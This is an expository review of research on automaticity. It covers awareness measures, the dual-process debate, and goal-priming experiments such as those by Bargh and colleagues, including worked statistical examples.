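The simplest awareness test is to ask people what they saw. Someone who noticed a flicker and half a letter may answer "nothing", because she does not count that as seeing a word. Most researchers therefore add a forced-choice test, in which participants must guess on every trial, for instance whether the hidden item was a word or a row of identical letters. Scores are often given as d′ ("d-prime"), the standardised rate of correct "word" answers minus the standardised rate of false ones:

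d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who cannot see the prime says "word" equally often on word trials and on the other trials, which gives a d′ of zero. Someone who says it on 53% of the word trials and 47% of the others has a d′ of about 0.15.

In Martens and Kiefer's experiment, prime visibility (d′) was 0.14 after the hard task, significantly above zero, and −0.08 after the easy task. This barely weakens their conclusion, because the primes had less effect in the condition where they were slightly more visible. Comparisons of this kind are among the best safeguards against a poor awareness test, because awareness cannot explain an effect that shrinks as visibility rises.

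The target can also help a person identify a half-seen prime. Someone who catches the first and last letters of "table" may work out the rest when the target "chair" appears. *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* (Kiefer, 2008) describes tests for this, in which people judged the appearance and meaning of masked words and performed at chance whether the word that followed was related or not.

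Individual scores are much less trustworthy than the average. In one of the tests Kiefer reports, the average d′ was zero, but individual scores ranged from −1.34 to 0.74. A large negative score would mean that someone saw the words and consistently gave the wrong answer, which is unlikely unless she had mixed up the keys. Most of this spread is probably due to chance, which must have affected the positive scores too.

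Luck in the test scores distorts results most when researchers test everyone, find that some people can see the primes, and keep only those who scored at chance. David Shanks described this problem in 2017. Luck contributes more to extreme scores than to average ones, so people selected for low scores will tend to score higher if they take the test again, an effect called regression to the mean.

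Suppose an awareness test has 100 trials with two possible answers, so that guessing gives 50 correct on average. Participants' true accuracy, the score they would average over endless repetitions, has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. Luck adds an error with a standard deviation of about 5, which is roughly what 100 trials produce. The share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people is then

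5² ÷ (5² + 5²) = 0.5

and the best estimate of someone's true accuracy is

60 + 0.5 × (score − 60).

For a participant who scored exactly 50, the estimate is 60 − 5 = 55, which is what she would score on average if she saw the prime on one trial in ten and guessed on the rest. By this estimate, bad luck lowered her score and led the researcher to put her in the "unaware" group.

Now suppose that the primes work only when people see them, and that priming increases by 2 ms for each point of true accuracy above 50. The whole sample will show 20 ms of priming. The participants who scored 50 will show 10 ms on average, because their true accuracy averages 55. The researcher will report 10 ms of unconscious priming although there is none.

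Fitting a line through everyone's scores and using it to estimate priming at chance produces the same error. Luck in the test scores halves the slope of the line, from 2 ms per point to 1. The line still passes through the average participant, who has a score of 60 and 20 ms of priming, so at a score of 50 it predicts 10 ms of priming instead of 0.

The size of the problem depends on how well the whole sample can see the primes. If true accuracy averaged 50 across the sample, the true accuracy of people who scored 50 would also average 50, and selecting them would do no harm. In Martens and Kiefer's first experiment, only one of 32 participants scored too high, so selection can hardly explain the result. In their second, six of 41 were excluded over their awareness of the primes. The average d′ of the rest was slightly below zero after both tasks, as one would expect if the exclusions had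 removed some lucky guessers and kept the unlucky ones. Researchers can avoid the bias by using one test to select participants and another to measure what they can see, or by making the primes so hard to see that nobody needs to be excluded.

### Typing, and the measurement of stopping

Typing, unlike masked priming, is intentional, and people know they are doing it. In 1975 L. H. Shaffer studied a highly skilled typist who could copy a text while reciting nursery rhymes or repeating speech she heard, with little loss of speed or accuracy. So intentional typing can be efficient. The result came from one person, though, and depended on the tasks. She could not type from dictation while reading another text aloud, which suggests that these two activities competed for something more specific than general attention.

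Typists are also unaware of much of what they do when they type. In a 2014 study that Gordon Logan co-authored, skilled typists filling in a blank keyboard from memory placed only about 15 of the 26 letters correctly. In a 2010 study, Logan and Matthew Crump secretly corrected some of typists' errors on the screen and inserted errors the typists had not made. The typists tended to take credit for the corrections and blame for the insertions, but their fingers slowed down only after the errors they had really made. Something in the control of their fingers was detecting mistakes that they did not consciously notice.

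In 1982 Logan used stop signals to test whether typing is uncontrollable. Typists who heard a tone usually stopped within a letter or two, even in the middle of a word. A stopped response leaves nothing to time, so two years later Logan and William Cowan published a method for working out how long stopping takes. They modelled responding and stopping as a race, in which the response occurs if it finishes first. Suppose half of someone's responses normally take less than 500 ms, and she fails to stop on half the trials when the signal comes at 250 ms. Stopping must then typically finish at 500 ms, about 250 ms after the signal.

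The method can also reveal an uncontrollable final stage. If people cannot stop the last part of a movement, their chance of stopping should not vary with when the signal comes during that part. Kleinsorge warns that these inferences depend on the two processes being independent. When the signal follows very quickly, people may have trouble perceiving it because they are still taking in the first stimulus. People who expect a signal may also delay their responses, and an experimenter could then mistake this caution for control.

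### Resisting what one cannot see

Many influences produce no visible movement that a stop signal could interrupt, so experimenters instead tell people about the influence and see whether they can counteract it. In 2006 Johan Karremans and colleagues found that flashing the name of a soft drink too briefly to see made thirsty people more likely to choose that drink. In 2013 Thijs Verwijmeren, Karremans and others warned some participants about subliminal advertising. The hidden brand name affected their choices less than it affected the choices of participants who were not warned.

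If participants really couldn't see the brand name, it influenced them without their awareness, but they could still counteract its influence when warned. The experiment doesn't show which process the warning affected. Warned participants may have prevented the name from making the drink attractive, or they may have felt drawn to the drink and picked something else out of suspicion, in which case they controlled their choice but not the priming.

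People cannot always correct for what they don't see. Prasad and Mishra (2019), in *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues*, describe an experiment by Peter McCormick in which a cue appeared on one side of the screen and people knew that the target would usually appear on the other. When they could see the cue, they shifted their attention to the opposite side, but when they couldn't, their attention went to the cue. The result may differ from that of the advertising study because choosing a drink leaves time for general suspicion, whereas resisting the cue would have required knowing which side it was on.

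Kiefer distinguishes control that people set up in advance from control in reaction to a stimulus. People can use only the first kind with stimuli they don't see, although they can also react to the consequences of those stimuli. Martens and Kiefer cite experiments in which hidden primes pointed to the wrong response on 80% of trials. Participants never saw the primes, but they noticed their own mistakes, and the primes then affected them less. Researchers still disagree about whether an unseen cue draws attention regardless of what people are looking for. Prasad and Mishra quote one team that thought the evidence showed unequivocally that it does, and another that had concluded that it does not.

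### Learning to like something

Researchers studying evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like something more after it has appeared with pleasant things, now test the features one at a time. According to early theories, a link forms simply because two things occur together, whether or not the person notices. In the standard demonstration, a 2001 experiment by Michael Olson and Russell Fazio, participants watched for certain targets in a stream of images. Apparently by chance, one cartoon creature kept appearing with pleasant words and pictures and another with unpleasant ones. Participants came to prefer the first creature, although most seemed not to have noticed the pairings.

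Tal Moran and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,478 participants in 2021. They found a small effect when they excluded participants who counted as aware by the original criterion, but no effect when they used any of three other criteria. The result therefore depends on how researchers decide who was aware, and a lenient criterion would leave some aware people in the sample. Olivier Corneille and Christoph Stahl reviewed the field in 2019 and found no conclusive evidence that this learning is automatic.

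Results for the other features are mixed. Gordy Pleyers and colleagues found in 2009 that a demanding second task during the pairings weakened the learning, so the learning does not seem to be very efficient. As with Gilbert and Hixon's memory load, the stage matters. A second task during learning might prevent people from forming a preference, or only from remembering later what it was based on. Mandy Hütter and Steven Sweldens tested control in 2018 by asking people to reverse the effect of some pairings and like what had appeared with unpleasant things. Their statistical model indicated that the pairings still had some influence in the original direction, which could mean that people cannot fully prevent the learning. But Corneille and others found the same pattern in 2019 when they only told people about pairings, so the pattern need not come from a link that forms by itself.

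The table gives the feature profile of each case. A blank cell means that the experiments described here did not test the feature.

| Process | Unaware? | Unintentional? | Efficient? | Uncontrollable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the word in the Stroop task | No | Yes, but it may depend on the goal of naming colours | Unclear: it depends on where attention is directed | Largely, while attention covers the whole word |
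| Activation of a stereotype | Not of the person's ethnicity | Yes | No | |
| Priming by a masked word | Of the prime | Yes, but it depends on the current task | Probably not | |
| Preparing the wrong task after a hidden figure | Of the figure | Yes | | |
| Slowing or stopping after a hidden stop signal | Of the signal | No, people had agreed to stop | | |
| Adding digits after a hidden "add" | Of the instruction | Yes | | |
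| Skilled typing | Of many details of the movements | No | Yes, with some second tasks | No |
| Choosing a drink after a hidden brand name | Of the brand name | Yes, as to its influence | | No, a warning weakened the effect |
| Shift of attention to a hidden cue | Of the cue | Yes | | Yes, in McCormick's experiment |
| Evaluative conditioning | Disputed | Yes, when the pairings seem incidental | Apparently not | Partly |

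## The dispute over whether mental processes still fall into two types

The experiments described so far are evidence against the claim that the four features always occur together, but the features may still usually do so. Most birds fly although penguins don't, so someone who knows only that an animal is a bird can reasonably guess that it flies. A defender of two types of mental process can treat skilled typing, which is intentional but efficient, as a similar exception, and maintain that most processes have nearly all of the four features or hardly any.

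Researchers went looking for processes that have some features of automaticity but not others, so a longer list of these exceptions would not show how common they are.

Dual-process theories depend heavily on the claim that the features of automaticity tend to occur together. These theories call intuitive processes Type 1 and reflective processes Type 2, or System 1 and System 2 in the terms Daniel Kahneman made famous. A psychologist who classifies a process by one feature can infer its other features from its type only if the features cluster in this way.

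### Has anyone shown that the features correlate?

Melnikoff and Bargh also attacked the weaker claim in 2018. They wrote that, for all anyone knows, an unconscious process is no more likely to be unintentional than intentional (quoted in Nadurak, 2021, *Dual-Process Theory as a Theory of the Classification of Information Processing Acts*). They called this the alignment problem. One of their examples is the puzzle of finding the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, although the answer is 5. They cannot stop the wrong answer from coming to mind, but they produce it while trying to solve the problem, so the process is both uncontrollable and intentional.

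Later that year they went further and wrote that there are good reasons to assume the features are completely uncorrelated. This is harder to accept, because if nobody has measured a correlation, it could still exist. There is also some reason to expect one, since practice seems to change at least two of the features together. With practice, Shiffrin and Schneider's trainees became more efficient and reported being less aware of what they were doing.

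### Defining features and typical correlates

Pennycook, De Neys and three other dual-process theorists replied in a letter, *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018). They objected that Melnikoff and Bargh had attacked a whole class of theories for an assumption that current theorists reject. They wrote that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy, and that whether other features correlate with it is a separate question.

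Two of the five, Evans and Stanovich, had made this case at length five years earlier in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They divided the usual list of features into those that define the two types and those that typically accompany them. Stanovich and Maggie Toplak had made the same distinction in *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* (2012).

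| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Does not require working memory; autonomous | Requires working memory; cognitive decoupling and mental simulation |
| Some typical correlates | Fast, nonconscious, automatic, associative | Slow, conscious, controlled, rule-based |

Working memory lets people hold and manipulate a limited amount of information for a few seconds. Cognitive decoupling means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes, as a traveller deciding when to leave does when she imagines missing her train. "Autonomous" here means that the process must run whenever its trigger appears, a stricter requirement than Bargh's.

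Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer took six dichotomies from the literature, which give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and argued that a two-type theory allows only two of them. Evans and Stanovich complained that this standard was impossible, and doubted that any theory in psychology could meet it. They wrote that they needed only one dichotomous property that is necessary and sufficient for belonging to a type.

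Their evidence includes experiments on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In a 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. They accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid ones with unbelievable conclusions, such as "some vitamin tablets are not nutritional". They also accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 10% when it wasn't. In later experiments, time pressure or a memory load made people's answers depend more on belief and less on logic. If these conditions had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, which could have weakened the influence of both belief and logic.

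This is good evidence that some part of logical reasoning needs time and capacity that the influence of belief does not. It bears on efficiency and speed, but does not show whether people were aware of the influence of belief or could have resisted it.

### What one defining feature is worth

Melnikoff and Bargh replied in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a theory has to make predictions, and that a defining feature predicts nothing if it doesn't correlate with any other feature. They also quoted their critics' own work. In 2017, Bago and De Neys had described Type 1 processing as fast, autonomous, unconscious and independent of working memory, which are most of the features that the critics' letter called unnecessary.

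The quotations are less damaging than they look, because Evans and Stanovich had said openly that they expected the features to be strongly correlated, and predicting a correlation doesn't make it part of a definition. The point about predictions is stronger. If Type 2 processing is defined as whatever needs working memory, then finding that a memory load disrupts it only confirms that the theorist applied the label correctly. The interesting predictions concern the correlated features, and Melnikoff and Bargh said nobody had tested those.

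The philosopher Aliya Dewey, in *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, reaches a similar conclusion while trying to rescue the two types. She points out that anyone can create two types by choosing an arbitrary amount of control and sorting processes into those below it and those above it. In her view, a division belongs in a science only if the two groups also differ in other interesting ways. She proposes dividing processes by whether they come before or after the moment when a person detects a conflict and brings in extra mental resources. She leaves open whether this happens all at once or by degrees, and whether the processes before and after it differ in enough other ways to justify the division.

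Theorists have not settled on the defining feature either. Gideon Keren objected that reliance on working memory is a matter of degree, so there is no natural point at which to divide the types. Valerie Thompson, another of the letter's signatories, decided against defining Type 2 processes as controlled because they can also start automatically. Evans later judged autonomy too broad to define Type 1, since it also covers processes such as visual perception, and added a feeling of rightness to the definition.

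Another problem with the 2013 definition is that it treats Type 1's two defining features, autonomy and independence from working memory, as nearly the same thing, although a process can have one without the other. In Gilbert and Hixon's experiment, stereotype activation was unintentional but failed under a memory load. It does not fit Type 1, because it did not run whenever its trigger appeared, but it was hardly hypothetical thinking, so it does not fit Type 2 either.

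Nadurak tries to avoid mixed cases by classifying smaller units. He divides a process into acts, each of which combines two pieces of information, such as "John" and "good man". An experienced doctor might know without deliberation that a class of drugs has many side effects, then deliberately work out that a new drug belongs to that class. The inference as a whole is only partly controlled, but each act is either controlled or not. This helps with the earlier worry that mixed profiles belong to whole tasks and not to their components. But it rules out only contradictions within a single feature, such as an act being both intentional and unintentional. An act could still be unintentional and conscious. Nadurak's criterion, "conscious control", also combines two of the features whose relation is in dispute.

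### What a process does and when it runs

A better definition of the two types would leave out all four features. Social psychologists distinguish a process's operating principle, which is how it turns an input into an output, from its operating conditions, which are the circumstances in which it can run. The four features describe operating conditions. If an experiment shows that people can still make a judgement under a memory load, researchers learn something about when people can make it but nothing about how they do so.

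A theorist can then define two processes by what they do and separately predict the conditions under which each operates. In Daniel Gilbert's account of how people judge others, an observer who sees a woman fidgeting first infers that she is an anxious person, and then corrects for the situation (she may be waiting for bad news, for example). Gilbert held that the inference takes little capacity and the correction takes a lot. This prediction partly failed in a 1993 study by Douglas Krull, where the order reversed when people set out to judge the situation instead of the person. They easily inferred that the situation was stressful, but a second task kept them from correcting for her personality. So using the same kind of information may take more or less capacity depending on the observer's goal.

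A dual-process theory defined this way can be tested, although critics often say it can't. The more features it predicts will occur together, the more combinations it rules out and the easier it is to refute. But if theorists define the two types by a condition, such as whether a process needs attention, no result can count against the theory. When an effect they attributed to System 1 turns out to need attention, they can move it to System 2.

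Research on implicit attitudes, the likes and dislikes that psychologists infer from performance on rapid tasks, shows the problems with treating these questions as one. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* (2021) reports that researchers assumed implicit and explicit attitudes differ at once in the kind of process, the conditions under which it operates and the mental representation behind it, and concludes that these assumptions have not held up. A response that people give before they can control it may come from the same stored attitude as one they give after reflection.

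### From 2021 to the newest exchanges

By 2021 De Neys, who had signed the letter, had lost interest in how many types there are. He credited the critics with helping to discard the view that the features always occur together, but compared the remaining choice between one type and two to choosing between religions. He thought no evidence could show whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, and that the answer has no bearing on how they work.

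De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, examined a different kind of alignment, between the type of process and the answer it produces. He used the term "exclusivity" for the assumption that some answers require deliberation because intuition cannot produce them. Suppose a person wins a prize for drawing a red marble and can choose a tray with 1 red marble among 10 or one with 9 among 100. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but many people prefer the large one because it has more red marbles. On the traditional account, someone whose intuition favours the large tray can choose the small one only by deliberating.

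De Neys found no solid evidence for exclusivity in research on logic, morality or cooperation. Early studies reported that time pressure and memory loads changed people's choices in the expected direction, but later ones often found little or no effect. In a 2019 meta-analysis by David Rand, limiting deliberation or favouring intuition increased prosocial choices by only 3.1% on average. Bago and De Neys found in 2017 that people who solved reasoning problems had often already given the right answer in their first, hurried response.

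De Neys thought his argument held whether there are one or two types, and he still treated time and effort as the marks of deliberation. But if intuition can also produce the logical answer, a correct answer is no longer a sign of Type 2, and the list of correlates is shorter. In the commentaries published with the article, some psychologists replied that the field had already given up exclusivity, while others argued that automatic responses to threats show it. Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, objected that his framework unnecessarily constrains models of mental processes. They concluded that how far a process has the features of either system is an empirical question, which is the decompositional view.

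The newest work continues to challenge the division into two types. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) argues that the distinction can explain less once logical intuitions count as Type 1, because sensitivity to logical structure used to identify Type 2. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, argue that one process underlies both. *Attention, memory and consciousness* (2026) gives an example of how that might work. Someone who sees a person holding a pistol may react to the pistol first because it is the more striking cue, and take in the face a moment later. A single process could produce both responses as the cues arrive, even though they look like a reflex followed by a considered judgement. The article contrasts this possibility with the experiments of the 1970s that supported two different modes.

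Still, having only one type of mental process would not settle whether the features correlate. If processes of that type ran with little attention exactly when people were unaware of them, those two features would be perfectly correlated.

### A sample that could settle it

To find out whether the features cluster, researchers would need to define a population of processes, sample from it without knowing which features each one has, and test every sampled process on all four features. They might list the components that current models assign to a hundred standard tasks and choose 40 at random. They would also need to set cut-offs for efficiency and control in advance, and keep the stimuli and the second task comparable across tests. Researchers could still dispute the choice of population, because the features could correlate differently among practised skills than among social judgements.

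The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the researchers have scored 40 processes on two of the features.

| Invented data | Efficient | Not efficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person unaware of the process | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Person aware of the process | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

For a table like this, the correlation is the product of the two cells that fit the pattern minus the product of the two that don't, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

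(14 × 14 − 6 × 6) ÷ √(20 × 20 × 20 × 20) = 160 ÷ 400 = 0.4

Most psychologists would take a correlation of 0.4 seriously, and defenders of two types could fairly say that unawareness and efficiency tend to go together. But 12 of the 40 processes, or 30%, are exceptions. Selective publication could turn the same data into a perfect negative correlation, if a critic published only those 12, or a perfect positive one, if a defender published only the other 28.

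Now suppose an experiment shows that people are unaware of another process from the same population. The chance that this process is efficient rises from 50% to 70%. Efficiency is then the better guess, but that guess would be wrong for about three in ten such processes. Inferring the whole bundle is riskier. If unawareness predicted each of the other three features with 70% accuracy, and the errors were independent, all three predictions would be right only about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

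Even the 70% applies only if nothing else is known about the process. Suppose that 5 of the 20 unaware processes in the table are cases of goal pursuit, and that 4 of those 5 are inefficient. The best estimate of the chance that an unaware goal pursuit is efficient would then be 20%, so it would be more sensible to guess that it is inefficient, even though the correlation across all 40 processes is still 0.4.

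## Priming experiments: goals activated without intention or awareness

One feature of a process doesn't reliably predict the others, so researchers have to test the features of goal pursuit directly. The classic goal-priming experiments addressed two of them, lack of intention and lack of awareness. The central claim was that incidental words can activate a goal a person never decided to adopt, and that the goal then guides her behaviour without her knowing it.

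The theory behind the priming experiments dates from 1990, when Bargh proposed that familiar situations can activate goals the same way they activate stereotypes. Bargh and Chartrand, in *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being*, explain how this automatic activation would develop. Someone who keeps choosing the same goal in the same kind of situation gradually stops needing to choose, until the situation alone activates the goal. A person who usually tries to impress people at parties might then start doing so at a party where she only meant to enjoy herself. Unlike people who practise the violin, who know that they are trying to make their playing automatic, she never set out to make her goal automatic, so she may not know that it has become so.

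Most laboratory experiments test only the last step of this theory. Experimenters assume that participants already associate words such as "succeed" with wanting to do well, rather than training them to pursue a goal in a particular situation. A 2003 study by Gráinne Fitzsimons and Bargh came closer to ordinary life. *Making sense of one's actions in an explanatory vacuum*, by Parks-Stamm, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, describes how the experimenters approached people waiting at an airport gate and asked them about either a friend or a colleague. Those asked about a friend were more willing to help the experimenter further, apparently because thinking of a friend activated the goal of helping.

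### The procedure

A typical experiment has three steps. The first is a word task that the experimenter presents as a language test. Participants might build sentences from jumbled words or look for listed words in a grid of letters. The experimenter randomly assigns them to a primed group, which gets some words related to a goal, or a control group, which gets neutral words.

Participants then do the target task, usually presented as a separate study. The task gives them a chance to pursue the goal, and the experimenter says nothing to connect it with the earlier words.

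Finally, the experimenter asks participants what they noticed. The questions usually go from general to specific: what the study was about, whether the tasks seemed connected, whether the first affected what they did in the second, and whether the words had a theme. The specific questions come last because asking about a connection can suggest one to somebody who hadn't thought of it. Experimenters often exclude anyone who guesses the connection.

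The best-known experiments using this procedure are the five in *The automated will* (Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2001). Lumer (2019) describes the first in *Unconscious Motives and Actions*. Participants looked for 13 words in a ten-by-ten grid. For the primed group, these included "win", "compete", "succeed", "strive", "attain", "achieve" and "master". Everyone then had ten minutes for each of three more grids, each hiding ten words for foods, bugs or colours. On average, the primed group found 26 of these 30 words and the control group found 21.5. None of the participants suspected that the first puzzle had affected their performance on the others.

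### Forming an impression without instructions

Chartrand and Bargh had already primed goals in 1996, by replacing the explicit instructions in two well-known experiments with primes. In one of the originals, published in 1980 by David Hamilton, Lawrence Katz and Von Leirer, participants read a list of things a person had done. Those told to form an impression of the person recalled more of the list than those told to memorise it. The first group also organised what they recalled by traits such as sociability and intelligence.

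Chartrand and Bargh gave no such instructions. Participants first took a supposed language test containing either words such as "judge" and "evaluate" or words such as "retain" and "hold". Then they read the list. As in the original study, participants primed with words about evaluation recalled more behaviours and grouped them more by trait.

The measure of grouping compares the order of recall with a random order. Let R be the number of times a participant follows one behaviour with another that illustrates the same trait. Then

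clustering = (R − expected R) ÷ (maximum R − expected R).

Suppose a participant recalls four sociable acts and four intelligent ones, and we count a repetition each time an act follows another of the same trait. A random order would contain three repetitions on average, and an order grouped completely by trait would contain six. If her order contains five, her score is (5 − 3) ÷ (6 − 3), or about 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect grouping. This measure has an advantage over counting words found in a puzzle, because participants who guess what the experimenter wants can try harder at the puzzle, but few would think of rearranging their memories by trait.

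In the second experiment, Chartrand and Bargh flashed words about evaluation and impression formation too briefly for participants to see. Participants then read about a person's behaviour, knowing only that they would have to answer questions about it later. The primed group formed an impression while reading, but the control group did not. No participant showed any awareness of having had a particular goal in mind, even under extensive questioning. However, anyone who expects questions about a person already has some reason to think about what that person is like, so the hidden words may have affected how participants prepared for the questions without giving them a new goal.

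McCulloch, Ferguson and colleagues (2008), in *Taking a closer look*, studied how such impressions form. In their first experiment, people primed with the goal of forming an impression were faster than a control group to work out which traits a person's behaviour implied. For example, they might think of honesty sooner after reading that a man returned a lost wallet. In the second experiment, primed participants were also more likely to link behaviours in memory with the traits they implied. These results make it more likely that the primes set off impression formation rather than just improving memory. They are weaker evidence that a goal was responsible, because a word such as "judge" might activate a practised way of reading about people without making anyone want to form an impression of them.

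### Cooperation, delay, persistence and resumption

The second experiment of Bargh and colleagues tested cooperation in a fishing game. Players decided how many fish to keep and how many to return to a shared lake, which would run out of fish if they kept too many. Some players had first worked with words related to cooperation, some were explicitly asked to cooperate, some had both the words and the request, and some had neither. The words and the request each led players to return more fish.

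The other three experiments were designed to show that the primes had activated a goal. Words about achievement might instead just make people see things in terms of achievement, so that a puzzle looks more like a test. To separate these possibilities, the third experiment had some participants judge a person whose behaviour could be interpreted as showing a drive to achieve, while others did word puzzles. Participants began either immediately after the priming or after a five-minute filler task. The effect on judgements faded over the delay, while the effect on puzzle performance more than doubled. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* recounts these results but could not reproduce the effect on performance.

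The fourth experiment tested persistence. Participants made as many words as they could from a set of letter tiles. The experimenter left the room and later told them over an intercom to stop. A hidden camera recorded what they did. More than half of the participants primed with achievement carried on after being told to stop, compared with about a fifth of the control group.

In the fifth study, the experimenter interrupted a word task and then let participants choose whether to return to it or rate how funny some cartoons were. The cartoons were meant to be the more enjoyable option. About two thirds of the primed group returned to the word task, compared with about a third of the control group.

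### Marks of a goal

Bargh and colleagues needed these tests because a word can affect behaviour without activating a goal. In an experiment that Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows published in 1996, participants could ask for their next task only by interrupting a conversation. 67% of those who had worked with words about rudeness interrupted, compared with 38% of a control group and 16% of those who had worked with words about politeness. Bargh and Chartrand explain this by a direct link between thinking of a kind of behaviour and doing it, which would not require participants to want to be rude. In *What have we been priming all these years* (2006), Bargh adds that priming a single concept such as aggression can affect perception, motivation, behaviour and evaluation. So a change in behaviour isn't enough to tell which of these the prime affected first.

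A delay should help distinguish goals from concepts. A concept tends to fade when nobody uses it. A goal, according to Bargh and colleagues, grows stronger until the person attains it, much as a hungry person thinks more about food the longer she waits for lunch. Their third experiment is the most convincing of the five on this point because, after a delay, the same words had a weaker effect on judgements but a stronger effect on puzzle performance. If the measure of judgements had only been less sensitive than the puzzles, the effect on judgements should still have grown, but by a smaller amount.

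Persistence and resumption are signs of a goal for a similar reason. Wanting to succeed gives someone a reason to keep working when she is supposed to stop, or to return to a dull task when a more amusing one is available, while merely having the idea of success in mind does not. These tests are less clear than the delay test, though, because words about achievement could have made the word task seem more worthwhile or the cartoons more frivolous. The primed participants might then have chosen the word task because they valued the options differently.

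Researchers have proposed another test of whether priming activates a goal, based on the goal's desirability. If the words "party" and "socialize" lead people to socialise by making them want company, pairing those words with something unpleasant should remove the effect. Engeser, Hagemeyer and Aarts tested this with 191 participants in *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation* (2018). The pairing had a weak effect in the predicted direction, but it was not significant overall and depended on how strongly participants were motivated to seek company.

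### Goals and habits

Repeated behaviour in a stable situation could also produce a habit, which resembles an automatic goal. But according to Wood et al. (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, surroundings trigger a habitual response directly, without first activating a goal. When a driver fastens her seatbelt out of habit, the action serves the goal of staying safe, but that goal need not cause the action or be active, even unconsciously.

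Some of the evidence comes from animals. In Anthony Dickinson's classic experiment, rats with long training in pressing a lever for food kept pressing it even when they no longer valued the food. Similarly, after extensive training to choose carrots, hungry people kept choosing them when they could have had M&Ms, regardless of their implicit attitudes to the two foods. In another study, a standard procedure for priming goals about how loudly to speak had no effect on people who habitually spoke loudly in the setting studied.

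Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argued in 2020 that goals drive all human action, including habits. They gave the example of a professor who walks to his usual entrance although he knows it is closed for renovation. On their view, a leftover goal of using that entrance overrides his goal of using another. Wood et al. think the familiar path simply triggers his usual walk. They object that Kruglanski and Szumowska's view is untestable in practice, because whenever an experimenter rules out one hidden goal, a defender can propose another.

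This objection is strong against a defender who chooses the goal after seeing the results, but weaker against one who names the goal in advance and predicts that removing it will stop the behaviour. The carrot study also does not fully rule out a goal, since an attitude to carrots is different from a goal of choosing them. Participants might have kept choosing carrots to do what they thought the task required. Still, several kinds of experiment make it unlikely that every habit depends on a hidden goal.

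If habits don't need goals, persistence alone is poor evidence of a goal, because habits persist too. Flexibility is better evidence, because a habit repeats the same response. A professor acting out of habit goes to the closed door, while one whose goal is to get inside will try another. In a 2009 study by Ran Hassin and colleagues, participants did a task in which the correct choices changed several times without warning. Those primed with achievement learned the new choices, but the others tended to persist with the old ones. *Nonconscious Goal Pursuit in Novel Environments* reports two further experiments in which priming achievement helped people learn the structure of an unfamiliar environment, for which they could not have had a suitable habit.

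### Four things a participant might not know

In any of these experiments, a participant might be unaware of the prime, of its influence on her, of having the goal, or of pursuing it. Being unaware of one does not mean being unaware of the others. A host may know that he wants his guests to like him but not notice that he has been flattering them all evening, in which case he is aware of having the goal but not of pursuing it. A woman may also notice that she is working unusually hard without knowing what she is trying to achieve.

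Most of the primes were visible words that participants had to read to do the first task. Because participants were aware of these words, the experimenters could claim at most that they were unaware of something other than the prime. The table lists each kind of unawareness, what would test it, and what evidence the experiments provide.

| Unaware of | Question that would test it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
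| The prime | Which words did you see? | Chartrand and Bargh hid the words in one experiment; the puzzles and language tests used visible words |
| Its influence | Did the first task affect the second? | Nobody suspected this in the first experiment with word puzzles |
| Having the goal | What were you trying to do? | No participant reported a particular goal in the experiment with hidden words |
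| Pursuing the goal | How far were you trying to cooperate? | In the fishing game, answers did not predict the behaviour of players whom nobody had asked to cooperate |

After the fishing game, players rated how committed they had been to cooperating. Players whom the experimenter had asked to cooperate tended to give higher ratings if they had returned more fish. Among the rest, ratings were not clearly related to the number of fish returned. This suggests that the primed players did not know how cooperative they had been trying to be. But a weak relation is easy to find in small groups, and the players who had been asked to cooperate also knew from the request what kind of behaviour they were rating.

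The claim that participants in the word-puzzle experiment did not know they had the goal is hard to accept as it stands. The experimenter had told everyone to find as many words as possible, so both groups knew they had that goal. The prime may have strengthened that goal, or added a goal of performing well by some higher standard. Asking participants whether the first puzzle affected the others would not show which of these happened, or whether they noticed.

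Reviewers often treat the different kinds of unawareness as equivalent. *Definitely maybe* discusses Hassin's proposal that unconscious processes can carry out every fundamental high-level function that conscious ones can. The studies he cites show that people were unaware either of a stimulus or of its influence. Unawareness of influence is not enough to support his conclusion. For example, a woman may not realise that coffee is helping her solve a crossword faster, but she still solves it consciously.

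### What the participants did not intend

The evidence for unintentionality is better, but it covers less than it may seem to. Because participants were randomly assigned to read different words, any reliable difference between the groups must come from the words and not from participants' prior plans. Participants did not read "succeed" in order to become ambitious, so if the word activated a goal, the activation was unintentional.

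The effort that followed may still have been intentional. A participant could find herself wanting to do well, decide to try hard, and search the grid on purpose. Random assignment can't rule this out, since it shows only what started the sequence.

Whether an action is intentional also depends on how we describe it. Lumer holds that an action is intentional under a description only if the person's intention included that description (and caused the action in the normal way). In the fishing game, a player had to choose how many fish to return, so she returned five intentionally, but she cooperated intentionally only if she also thought of returning them as cooperating. Someone who kept making words after the stop signal presumably meant to write each word, though she may not have meant to disobey.

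### An ordinary desire with an unnoticed source

Lumer argues that primed decisions are much more conscious than Bargh assumes. He admits that many of the reported effects may not be real, but thinks some priming of this kind probably occurs and needs explaining. On his account, it is mainly the influence of the prime that people fail to notice.

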